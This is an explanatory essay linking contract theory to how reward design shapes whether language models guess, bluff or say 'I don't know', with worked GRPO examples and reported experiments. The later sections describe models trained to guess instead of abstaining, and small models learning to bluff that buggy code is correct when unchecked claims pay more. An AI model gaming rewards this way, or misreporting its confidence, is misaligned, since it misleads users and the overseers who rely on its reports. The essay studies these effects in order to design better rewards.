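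The more harm an error does, the less a linear contract can reward knowledge. If an error harms the user 99 times as much as a correct answer helps, silence earns 0.99 and a correct answer earns only 0.01 more. Barron and colleagues similarly find in their model that as the worst possible result gets worse, it becomes more expensive to get effort from the agent without also tempting him to gamble, and the principal eventually settles for almost no effort.

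### Why principals like convex pay

Many contracts have convex pay even though it encourages gambling. Robert Innes gave the standard explanation in 1990. He considered a manager with limited liability who must be persuaded to work hard but can't gamble, and assumed that neither side's payoff may fall when the results improve. If both sides are risk-neutral, the best contract is debt, under which the manager hands over everything up to a fixed amount and keeps the rest. The same contract leads Jensen and Meckling's owners, who can gamble, to take bad risks.

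Very good results are the best evidence of hard work. A principal who pays for mediocre results spends part of her money on people who would have achieved them without working hard. If she pays only for the top result, she gets more effort for each pound.

In the project from Dütting and colleagues, the principal saves 0.5 on average by paying only for the high outcome instead of using a linear contract. The project yields either 7 or 1. High effort costs the agent 2 and yields 7 five times out of six, while moderate effort costs 1 and yields 7 half the time. Paying the agent 3 only when the project yields 7 is just enough to get high effort, and it costs the principal 2.5 on average. To get the same effort with a linear contract, she has to give the agent half of whatever the project yields, which costs her 3 on average.

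Now suppose that when the project yields 1, the agent can gamble it for a one-in-seven chance of 7, which has the same average. A certain 1 earned him nothing, but the gamble earns him 3/7 on average. Moderate effort produces a 1 more often, so gambling adds more to his expected pay under moderate effort than under high effort. After subtracting the cost of effort, he can now expect about 0.71 from moderate effort and about 0.57 from high effort. He therefore switches to moderate effort and gambles. To get high effort back, the principal must raise the payment for a 7 to 3.5. Her average cost is then 3, the same as under the linear contract, so she no longer saves anything.

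Developers have a comparable reason to like binary rewards, because they make models more accurate. *KARL* (2026) trained models with such a reward on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy rose, even on tests that differed from the training questions, but the models completely stopped abstaining and made many errors. This is the same combination of better performance and more gambling, though it doesn't test Innes's theory, since a model in training isn't weighing the unpleasantness of work against pay.

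### Malcomson's objection

A risk-neutral person whose losses are limited behaves like someone who enjoys risk. But this argument from convexity takes the pay schedule as given. Malcomson (2011), in *Do Managers with Limited Liability Take More Risky Decisions?*, calls it "not a complete argument" because an owner can choose the schedule, and a competent one will take the manager's limited liability into account.

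If the manager already has all the information needed for a decision, the owner can solve her problem easily by paying him a salary of $200,000, plus or minus one dollar for every $10,000 the firm gains or loses. His pay then rises and falls with the firm's return, so he ranks every decision as she does. Even a loss of $100 million would cost him only $10,000, which his salary would cover.

The difficulty starts when the manager must do research to find out which decision is best. A share of one dollar in every $10,000 won't persuade many people to spend months on it. A larger share would, but the salary must then cover the manager's share of the worst possible loss, which soon becomes very expensive. The owner can save money by paying less for results that are typical of a manager who hasn't done the research. If those are the safe results, the lower pay pushes the manager towards risk,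 and if they are the risky ones, it makes him more cautious than the owner would be with the same information.

Malcomson's main example is a manager who has to name a price without knowing how much the buyer would pay. A higher price is riskier. If research mostly reveals upper limits on what buyers can afford, managers who have done the research tend to ask for less, so a sale at a modest price is a sign of diligence. The owner then has a reason to reward such sales relatively well, which makes the manager more cautious. If research instead reveals a minimum that the buyer will certainly pay, informed managers ask for more, and the owner's rewards encourage the manager to take more risk.

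Palomino and Prat (2002) took the objection further in an earlier paper, *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*. They found that the best contract for a fund manager who controls the riskiness of a portfolio pays a fixed bonus for any return above a threshold, which is very close to a binary reward. Part of the difference arises because their managers have less freedom than those in Barron and colleagues' model, who can add any fair gamble they like.

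Much also depends on where the principal puts the threshold. A model can answer a question wrongly, admit uncertainty or answer correctly. The usual binary reward puts the threshold just below a correct answer, while the reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* puts it just above a wrong one, so that admitting uncertainty also earns full marks.

So limited liability doesn't always lead to more risk-taking. But the objection applies only if a principal has set the reward for each outcome with the agent's likely behaviour in mind, and there is little sign that anyone chose the usual reward for "I don't know" this way. None of the four older benchmarks examined in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives a positive reward for abstaining. The usual score of zero seems to be a by-product of checking whether an answer matches a reference answer.

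*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) lists reasons why reward functions, like contracts between people, leave things out. Designers may not have thought of a situation, or may have decided that covering it wasn't worth the work. The paper also draws on a result about agents with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. A principal may do better to weaken the reward for the measurable tasks, so that the agent doesn't neglect the others. Accuracy is easy to measure, and a model rewarded for it can neglect to admit ignorance when it should.

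One could still defend the zero reward for silence on Malcomson's own terms. A lazy agent can always stay silent, so an owner who wants to save money has a reason to pay nothing for silence. This defence depends on the owner needing to save money.

### What it costs to pay for silence

In *Risking Other People's Money*, DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi analyse a human manager who can secretly gamble with a project. The only way to stop him is to pay him well when the project earns nothing, which can be expensive. Suppose the project earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. By gambling, the manager can raise the chance of success by five percentage points, but he adds a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the investors 10. On average, the investors gain 0.05 from the extra successes and lose 0.10 from the disasters, so the gamble leaves them 0.05 worse off.

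Suppose also that the manager must get 0.1 more for a success than for a zero, or he will slack off or divert the money. The gamble then gains him 5% of 0.1, or 0.005. To deter him, the investors must pay him 0.5 for a zero, so that the 1% chance of losing that pay offsets the gain. He then gets 0.5 for a zero and 0.6 for a success, or 0.55 on average, which is more than the 0.5 that the project earns. The investors do better if they pay him 0 for a zero and 0.1 for a success and let him gamble. They then keep about 0.4 on average, allowing for the occasional disaster.

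DeMarzo and colleagues find a cheaper way to discourage gambling when a disaster can show who has been careful. A building that survives an earthquake is evidence that the builder didn't cut corners, and a bank that survives a crisis may deserve a bonus for the same reason. With the numbers above, the investors could promise 0.5 to a manager whose project survives the event that would have exposed a gamble. They would pay this bonus only 1% of the time, so it would cost them 0.005 on average.

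A developer training a model needs neither the savings nor the earthquake, because the grader sees every wrong answer and every "I don't know" on the practice questions, and points cost no money. Malcomson's owner could avoid distorting decisions by paying a high salary and a share of the returns, but rejects this solution only because it is expensive. In training, the salary would consist of points, so that expense doesn't arise.

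The developer can even use the contract that is hardest for a human principal to offer, in which the agent bears the full consequences of every decision. Adding 3 to each of the user's values gives rewards of 4 for a correct answer, 3 for silence and 0 for an error. No reward is negative, but the model still receives 3 less for an error than for silence, which equals the user's loss.

This version also deals with the worry about effort. Suppose a web search would raise a model's confidence from 40% to 80%, and the developer deducts 0.1 points for the time it takes. The search is worth 0.2 to the user, who would otherwise get "I don't know". Under rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0, the search raises the model's expected reward only from 0.75 to 0.80, which is less than the deduction, so the model does better to skip it and say "I don't know". Under rewards of 4, 3 and 0, the search raises the expected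 reward from 3 to 3.2, which is more than the deduction. A human principal would have to pay four times as much to make this change, but a developer only has to change two numbers in the reward. A generous reward for "I don't know" may still make a model try fewer answers during training.

Results from contract theory often don't hold in a new setting. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, warns that they can be very sensitive to modelling assumptions, and notes that most of them assume someone can enforce the contract. A commenter replied that for an AI system the "contract" is a metaphor for the goals its makers give it, so there is nothing for a court to enforce. The abstention credit is less fragile than most such results because it needs only the user's values for three outcomes, and a model that can roughly estimate how likely it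 is to be right and maximises its average reward.

This assumes that the developer wants what the user wants. Barron and colleagues also consider principals who like risk, such as the shareholders of a bank who expect the government to rescue it. A developer can be in a similar position. If a high place on an accuracy leaderboard brings in customers, and those customers bear most of the harm from wrong answers, the developer's payoff has a floor. Such a developer may prefer a model that bluffs, and so won't add the credit even though it is free.

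## How training turns a payoff table into a habit

Whichever reward a developer chooses, the training program uses it as a number to decide which responses to make more likely. The number never appears in the text the model reads, and the payoffs shape the model's behaviour even if it doesn't want points or know that anyone is scoring it. If guesses get a higher reward than "I don't know", training makes guessing more common, whether or not the model computes anything like an expected value.

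### Group relative policy optimization

A common procedure for this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics problems. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.
2. A grader gives each response a reward.
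3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each of these rewards. The result is the response's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

An older method, PPO, estimates how much reward to expect using a second model, often about as large as the one being trained. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops this step, and so does the example below.

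Every word of a response gets the same advantage. If "He was born on 3 July" has an advantage of 0.75, training makes "He was born on" more likely along with the date.

*COPO* (2025) explains that the direction of the update depends only on how a response compares with the rest of its group. A response that earns nothing, or even loses points, can therefore still become more likely.

### Eight responses to one question

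Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question. Two are correct, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". Under a binary reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the responses total 2 points and average 0.25. If each wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the total is 2 − 4 = −2 and the average is −0.25.

| Response | Number | Binary reward | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Advantage |
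|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

The binary reward favours guessing, even though it discourages each wrong answer exactly as much as each abstention, because the model can't reliably tell which of its answers will be correct but can become more or less likely to answer at all. The six answers earned an average of 1/3 of a point under the binary reward and lost an average of 1/3 of a point with the penalty, while the abstentions earned nothing in either case.

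The same comparison applies to individual words. If all six answers begin with "He was born on", the binary reward gives that opening an advantage of 0.75 twice and −0.25 four times, or +0.5 in total. "I don't know" gets −0.5 in total. With the penalty, the total for the opening becomes negative and the total for "I don't know" becomes positive.

This agrees with the break-even confidence, since a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only above one half, and only a third of the model's answers were correct. Had four of the six answers been correct, the group's average would have been +0.25 and each abstention would have had an advantage of −0.25. In general, an abstention scores above the group's average exactly when the share of answers that are correct is below the break-even confidence, so nobody has to tell the model the threshold.

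Changing a binary reward from 1 or 0 to 1 or −1 only doubles the advantages, so errors and abstentions still get the same advantage.

### When every response earns the same

If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Penalizing wrong answers doesn't help, because eight rewards of −1 still average −1. *RePO* (2025) notes that zero advantages are most common on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model.

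Li and Ng (2025) prove in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that, under binary rewards, training does not move a model away from a wrong answer it is certain to give. Shifting any probability to the correct answer would raise the model's expected reward, but the model never produces that answer, so training has nothing to reinforce.

A small chance of a correct answer often isn't enough either. If each response has a 1% chance of being correct, only about 8% of groups of eight responses will contain a correct one. With groups of 64, the figure is about 47%.

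A binary reward also gives no training signal on questions where every response in the group is an error or an abstention, which are the questions where a user would most want the model to abstain. Suppose six responses are wrong and two are "I don't know". Under the binary reward, all eight advantages are zero. With an error penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.75, so each abstention gets an advantage of +0.75 and each error gets −0.25.

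In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked such groups while training a model with a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The share of abstentions rose in groups that contained only errors and abstentions, and fell in groups that also contained a correct answer. They call these last groups "anti-abstention", which is slightly too simple, because the group of eight in the table contains two correct answers and the reward still favours abstaining.

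A penalty for errors can encourage a model to say "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it during training. Otherwise, no group will contain an abstention to compare with the errors.

### How the habit spreads

A binary reward doesn't directly discourage abstaining on hopeless questions, so a model must learn to guess on them from its practice on others. It can do so because the same parameters produce all its responses. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* models the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate that different questions share, so training the model to answer one question also makes it somewhat more likely to answer the rest.

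*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific account. When a model trains on questions about things it knows little about, it struggles to learn the individual answers. It can still learn whatever kind of response does best across all such questions, and it falls back on that response when it later meets an unfamiliar question.

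They first showed this without rewards, by training a model on example answers to multiple-choice questions. For the unfamiliar questions, they included only examples whose answer was B or C. On new questions, the model still favoured the right letter when the subject was familiar, but its answers moved closer to an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

Kang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with two reward rules. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for an error, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. A random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar test questions, the model trained under the first rule increasingly guessed at random, and the one trained under the second increasingly abstained. The penalty for errors therefore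 discouraged guessing only when abstaining lost fewer points than an error. The training used PPO, so the result doesn't depend on the details of GRPO.

A habit of abstaining can also spread to other datasets. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with their ternary reward on one set of factual questions, CRAG, and then tested it on three others without giving it any documents. Abstentions rose from about 7% to 25% on Natural Questions, from 12% to 48% on HotpotQA, and from 25% to 76% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. The share of correct answers barely changed on the first two and fell from 10.5% to 8.2% on MuSiQue.

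The habit of abstaining can also spread to questions the model could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which trains a model on examples that give "I don't know" as the right response to questions it has repeatedly failed. The trained model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy was 2.4%, compared with 83.0% for the original model. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on only 2.7% of these problems and got 84.6% right.

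### Errors that begin in pretraining

Rewards can explain why a model answers when it is unsure, but many of its wrong answers begin in pretraining, when it learns to imitate its training text.

Some of what a language model learns, such as spelling, follows rules, so the model can handle cases it has never seen. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts such systematic facts with arbitrary ones, such as the year *The Shining* was published. No rule determines that year, so a model has to learn it from repeated mentions.

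A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many arbitrary facts a model will be missing. Suppose an ecologist records 100 animals, and 20 of them are the only member of their species on the list. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will belong to people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for these people too. Only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

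Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and colleagues later extended it to models that respond to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". Roughly, it says that

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration.

The exact bound also subtracts two corrections. One is 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, or about half a percentage point for birthdays. The other shrinks as the amount of training text grows.

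Miscalibration here means a mismatch between the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text and how often that text occurs. It doesn't refer to the confidence the model states in its answers. Pretraining tends to keep this mismatch small. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text very poorly.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination changes with the share of training facts that appear only once. They used very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Perfectly calibrated models would have hallucinated more, but miscalibration rose along with that share.

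They also showed that deliberate miscalibration can reduce hallucination. Near the end of training a small language model on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, probably because the model became more likely to produce facts it had learned well. With two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

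The bound is only a minimum, and some errors have other causes. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as expected for facts that appear many times. But they have often invented books and articles, even though people usually mention real publications in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models have also miscounted letters in words because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

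Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a false birthday. This makes the model a worse imitation of its training text but a more reliable source. However, no scoring rule can supply a birthday the model has never seen.

### The objection that models don't choose

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that guessing can explain hallucination only if the model could have withheld an answer, and that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, can't do this because it "simply computes the next token" (a word or part of a word). In their view, a model hallucinates when it has to continue a text for which its training offers little guidance. They also argue that the model has no internal state that corresponds to ignorance, so it can't tell when to abstain, however much a developer rewards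 abstention.

A model always produces some text, and that text can be "I don't know", which has some probability just as a made-up date does. GRPO compares the rewards for the two responses and shifts probability from one to the other, so it needs no separate mechanism for staying silent. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe abstention as "just another token sequence" and accept that incentives may make guesses less frequent.

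Wei and colleagues tested whether incentives affect how often a model abstains. They ran the test on CRAG, with a model that could consult retrieved documents, and varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. Before training, the model abstained on about 8% of questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
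|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

The model abstained more than twice as often with the highest reward for abstaining as with the lowest, and it made about two fifths fewer errors. When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions the same reward as errors, the model almost completely stopped abstaining.

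The model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining declined to answer 84.5% of a set of questions that almost none of the tested methods could answer, compared with 24.0% of all questions. It had evidently learned to use some signal that separates hard questions from easier ones, rather than abstaining at random. This counts against the claim that a model can't tell when to abstain.

Ackermann and Emanuilov would probably call that signal a learned pattern rather than the model's knowledge of its own ignorance. They may be right, but the incentive account doesn't depend on the difference, because a learned pattern is useful as long as it appears more often when the model would be wrong.

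Their own evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's answers against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests covering philosophers and American rivers, no false answer got through. The design nearly guarantees this if the database is accurate. The result shows that an outside check can stop errors the model would otherwise make, but it leaves open whether rewards could also reduce them.

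The objection is much stronger against the idea that better incentives could eliminate hallucination. A pattern that predicts errors on one kind of question may be missing from another, and the model will then answer wrongly without any sign of doubt. Even on the hardest questions, the model Wei and colleagues trained gave wrong answers 15.5% of the time.

Much stronger models also misjudge what they know. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models how much credit they would get for abstaining, and the models generally abstained more as the credit rose. But at credits of 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

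## What models learn when only correct answers are paid

If training rewards only correct answers, a model should gradually stop saying "I don't know", even to questions that can't be answered. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, looked for this effect by using OpenAI's o3-mini to make ordinary competition mathematics problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. One original problem describes a run of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, gives the average after one is erased, and asks which number is missing. The altered version leaves out the starting point, so the missing number can't be determined. A model with the usual training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

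### Unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues trained four small open models on about 40,000 solvable problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. All four became less likely to give that reply on unanswerable questions, and the largest falls exceeded 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

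Before this training, the models refused on average at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions, so they were already guessing most of the time.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares models trained only on solvable problems with models trained on the mixture.

| Model | Refused: word problems | Refused: factual questions | Refused: spoiled competition problems | Correct: solvable school problems |
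|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

Three of the models ended up refusing far more often than they had before any of this training. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up about 30% of the mixture. Accuracy fell by at most ten percentage points, and that drop was on a test of only 40 problems. When half the problems were unanswerable, accuracy fell more, and Qwen2.5-7B's average on solvable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

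The reward in the mixture is still binary, but "I don't know" is now the correct answer to one problem in ten. Suppose a model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at u, and its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable at p. Saying "I don't know" then earns u on average, and attempting an answer earns (1 − u)p. If u is 10% and p is 5%, saying "I don't know" earns 0.10 and guessing earns about 0.05. If the problem is obviously answerable, u is zero, so saying "I don't know" earns nothing and the model should guess however small p is.

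So the mixture teaches a model to spot defective questions, which is a different skill from noticing its own ignorance. Shi and colleagues conclude that their models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, citing the factual questions, which were unrelated to mathematics. But nobody could answer those questions either (one asks where all aliens are located). A question about someone's birthday does have an answer, and this reward still encourages a model that doesn't know the date to make one up.

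Comparing refusals before and after training also doesn't show what caused the difference. Training changed many things about the models at once, and Shi and colleagues didn't train a second set of models on the same solvable problems with a different reward for "I don't know".

### More attempts after training

Other models show the same pattern on factual questions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the questions to which models gave no recognisable answer. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3 with reinforcement learning, left 81.

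R1 was also the better model. On the questions that both models attempted, it got 34.6% right, compared with 27.5% for V3, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. But Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy as modest on the questions that only it attempted. A comparison of overall accuracy mixes these two effects.

Results for two Qwen models suggest that something other than the reward caused the extra attempts. Tu and colleagues compared each original model with a version trained to imitate written-out reasoning and with one that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

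| Model family | Unanswered: original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Almost all of the change came from imitation. The examples were R1's output, so the Qwen models may have copied a habit that R1 had learned from rewards. But imitation can produce the habit without rewards. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B simply to reproduce the correct answers to a set of questions, it stopped abstaining altogether, presumably because none of its examples contained "I don't know".

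### Changing one number in the reward

To isolate the effect of the reward, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B twice each on the same questions, changing only the reward. The binary reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The ternary reward was the same except that it gave 0 for "I don't know".

The results below are for CRAG, the set of factual questions on which they trained the models. The models could consult retrieved documents.

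| Model | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| | 1, −1, −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| | 1, 0, −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before training | 49.0% | 38.4% | 12.6% |
| | 1, −1, −1 | 53.7% | 45.3% | 1.0% |
| | 1, 0, −1 | 50.4% | 17.3% | 32.3% |

*Rewards are for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, in that order.*

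The binary reward subtracted a point for every wrong answer, but abstentions still almost disappeared because "I don't know" lost the same point. A reward floor at zero therefore can't explain the guessing.

The size of the negative reward makes no difference either. Wei and colleagues used the original form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 have exactly the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, whether the others receive a reward of 0, −1 or −100.

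The binary reward produced the most accurate models, so it suits anyone who cares only about accuracy. For every 100 questions, the binary Llama model got 3.7 more right than the ternary one and 20.1 more wrong, so only about 16% of its extra answers were correct. The two models would tie with a penalty of 0.18 points per wrong answer, and the ternary model would score higher with any larger penalty. For Qwen, the models would tie at about 0.12 points.

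The pattern held in all sixteen of Wei and colleagues' comparisons, which tested both models on four sets of questions, with and without documents. Models trained with the binary reward abstained on at most 5% of the questions, while those trained with the ternary reward abstained on at least 21%. On CRAG's hardest questions, which almost none of the methods could answer, the Llama model trained with the binary reward gave a wrong answer nearly every time.

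Wei and colleagues also tried something close to the mixture of solvable and unanswerable problems. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled it as beyond the model's knowledge if every answer was wrong. For those questions, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other response earned −1, while the other questions kept the binary reward. Llama's wrong answers fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and it abstained on about 11% of questions.

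This helped much less than the plain ternary reward, which needs no labels. Adding the labels to the ternary reward did not improve results. Wei and colleagues attribute this to fixing the labels before training, since which questions the model can answer changes during training. The labels also miss many questions that the model would do better not to answer. If a model gets a question right 5% of the time, at least one of 256 answers will almost certainly be correct, so the question keeps the binary reward, which still rewards guessing.

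More frequent abstention explains only part of the improvement. CRAG contains questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", where a blind guess is right about half the time and so has about the same expected reward as abstaining under the ternary reward. On these questions, the ternary model's wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while its abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the change was a rise in correct answers from about 50% to 69%, which the comparison of expected rewards doesn't explain.

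### When nobody can check the safe answer

Wei and colleagues had a reference answer for every question, but developers often have only a partial check. Tests can reveal a bug in a program, but they generally can't show that it has none. A reward for saying "this program is correct" will therefore sometimes go to a model that has missed a bug or hasn't looked for one.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov trained models under a reward of this kind. The model sees a short Python function and a description of what the function should do. Half of the functions are correct, and the other half contain one small change that breaks them. The model can respond in two ways:

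- It can say that the function is correct. This earns b points, and nobody checks it.
- It can say that the function has a bug and give an input on which it fails. This earns r points if a program confirms the failure, and nothing otherwise.

When a function is broken, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always gets a reward of b. An honest attempt gets a reward of r only if the model finds an input that works, which happens with probability p, so its average reward is pr. If both rewards are 1 and p is 0.7, honesty earns 0.7 on average and bluffing earns 1. The developer would have to raise r above 1/0.7, or about 1.43, to make honesty the better choice.

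The same break-even confidence calculation applies here, but the risk is reversed. Unlike on ordinary questions, where saying "I don't know" is safer than guessing, the model takes a risk by being honest and can avoid it by bluffing.

The same comparison determines what GRPO reinforces. Suppose four of eight responses to a broken function are bluffs and the other four are honest attempts that succeed 70% of the time. With both rewards set to 1, the average reward is 0.85, so a bluff has an advantage of +0.15 and an honest attempt averages −0.15. Changing the proportion of bluffs changes the size of these advantages but not their sign. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that honesty would survive training when pr/b is above 1 and collapse when it is below 1. They measured p before training, so the prediction needed no adjustment to fit the results.

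They tested it in seven conditions. Two used different models on the Python task. Four used logic puzzles, in which the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from given rules and facts. A model can prove that a conclusion follows, or show that it doesn't by listing everything that does, but they deliberately gave a reward of b for answering "it follows" without a proof. The puzzles had two levels of difficulty, with two conditions at each level. One of the two began with extra training that rewarded only checked answers, which raised p.

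The seventh condition was school mathematics with a penalty for wrong answers. The safe choice there is "I don't know", so a collapse means the model abstains on questions it could have answered.

| Condition | p before training | Highest pr/b at which every run collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Easier puzzles, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
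| Harder logic puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Harder puzzles, after extra training | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

A run survived if the model still gave the honest verdict at least 60% of the time at the end, and it collapsed if the model did so 20% of the time or less. For mathematics, the same thresholds apply to the share of problems the model answered.

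No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. This supports the prediction well in one direction, although many of the gaps are wide and most of the figures at either end rest on a single run. The models were also small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Below 1, the prediction was less reliable, because some models stayed honest when the payoffs favoured bluffing.

Those exceptions happened because p can change. Training with a real check rewards only the attempts that work, so the model gets better at them. If p rises enough while the model is still making honest attempts, honesty earns more reward than bluffing and becomes more common again. If bluffs replace the honest attempts first, the model has none left to learn from. The race in the paper's title is between these two processes.

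Bottman and Oblomkov tested the explanation by replacing the checker with a lottery. An honest verdict earned the reward r at random, with probability equal to the model's original success rate, regardless of the quality of its evidence. The average reward at the start of training was the same as with the checker, but the model earned nothing extra by improving. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived and two ended between survival and collapse.

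Every lottery run at pr/b = 0.95 collapsed. On the easier puzzles with the same starting ratio, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest, but then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the ratio above 1.

Because the two rewards had the same average value at the start, comparing them isolates the effect of checking. The runs at different values of r and b likewise isolate the effect of the payoffs. Together with the experiment by Wei and colleagues, these results are strong evidence that the reward can cause a small model to bluff.

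### Too little pay for honesty, and too much

A run just above the threshold can still look bad at first. Training on correct functions rewards the verdict "correct", which makes the model more likely to give that verdict about any function, including broken ones. This effect fades as the model learns to give the right verdict consistently on correct functions, but until then it can outweigh a small advantage for honesty.

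On the easier puzzles, this early dip in honesty was shallow. Runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 started at 99% honesty, fell to between 84% and 94%, and finished between 94% and 98%. On the Python task at a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped such a run early could easily conclude that the reward had failed.

When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of the Python models on broken functions alone, the dip went away. After ten steps the model reported a bug in 92% of broken functions, compared with 26% when the training set also included correct functions. But nothing in the training now discouraged false alarms, and by step 30 the model labelled every correct function buggy, although it had labelled 80% of them correct before training.

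Rewarding bug reports too heavily can have a similar effect even when both correct and broken functions are present. At pr/b = 2, both Python models recognised about as many correct functions after 100 steps as before training. At pr/b = 3, the share of correct functions they recognised fell to 13% for one model and 30% for the other within 40 steps, and had recovered only to 45% and 52% after 100 steps. By then, the models reported bugs in 93% and 87% of the broken functions, so a test with only broken functions would have made this reward look excellent.

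Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted a ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2 by measuring how far an update on one kind of function shifts the model's verdict on the other. The ceiling's exact position is uncertain because each model had only one run on each side of it. The simple comparison of pr with b has no ceiling because it treats each question separately, while in practice a habit the model learns on one question affects the others.

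A developer may still want a low reward for honest attempts in the long run. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for checked attempts, so that the model improves, and cutting it once the new success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1.

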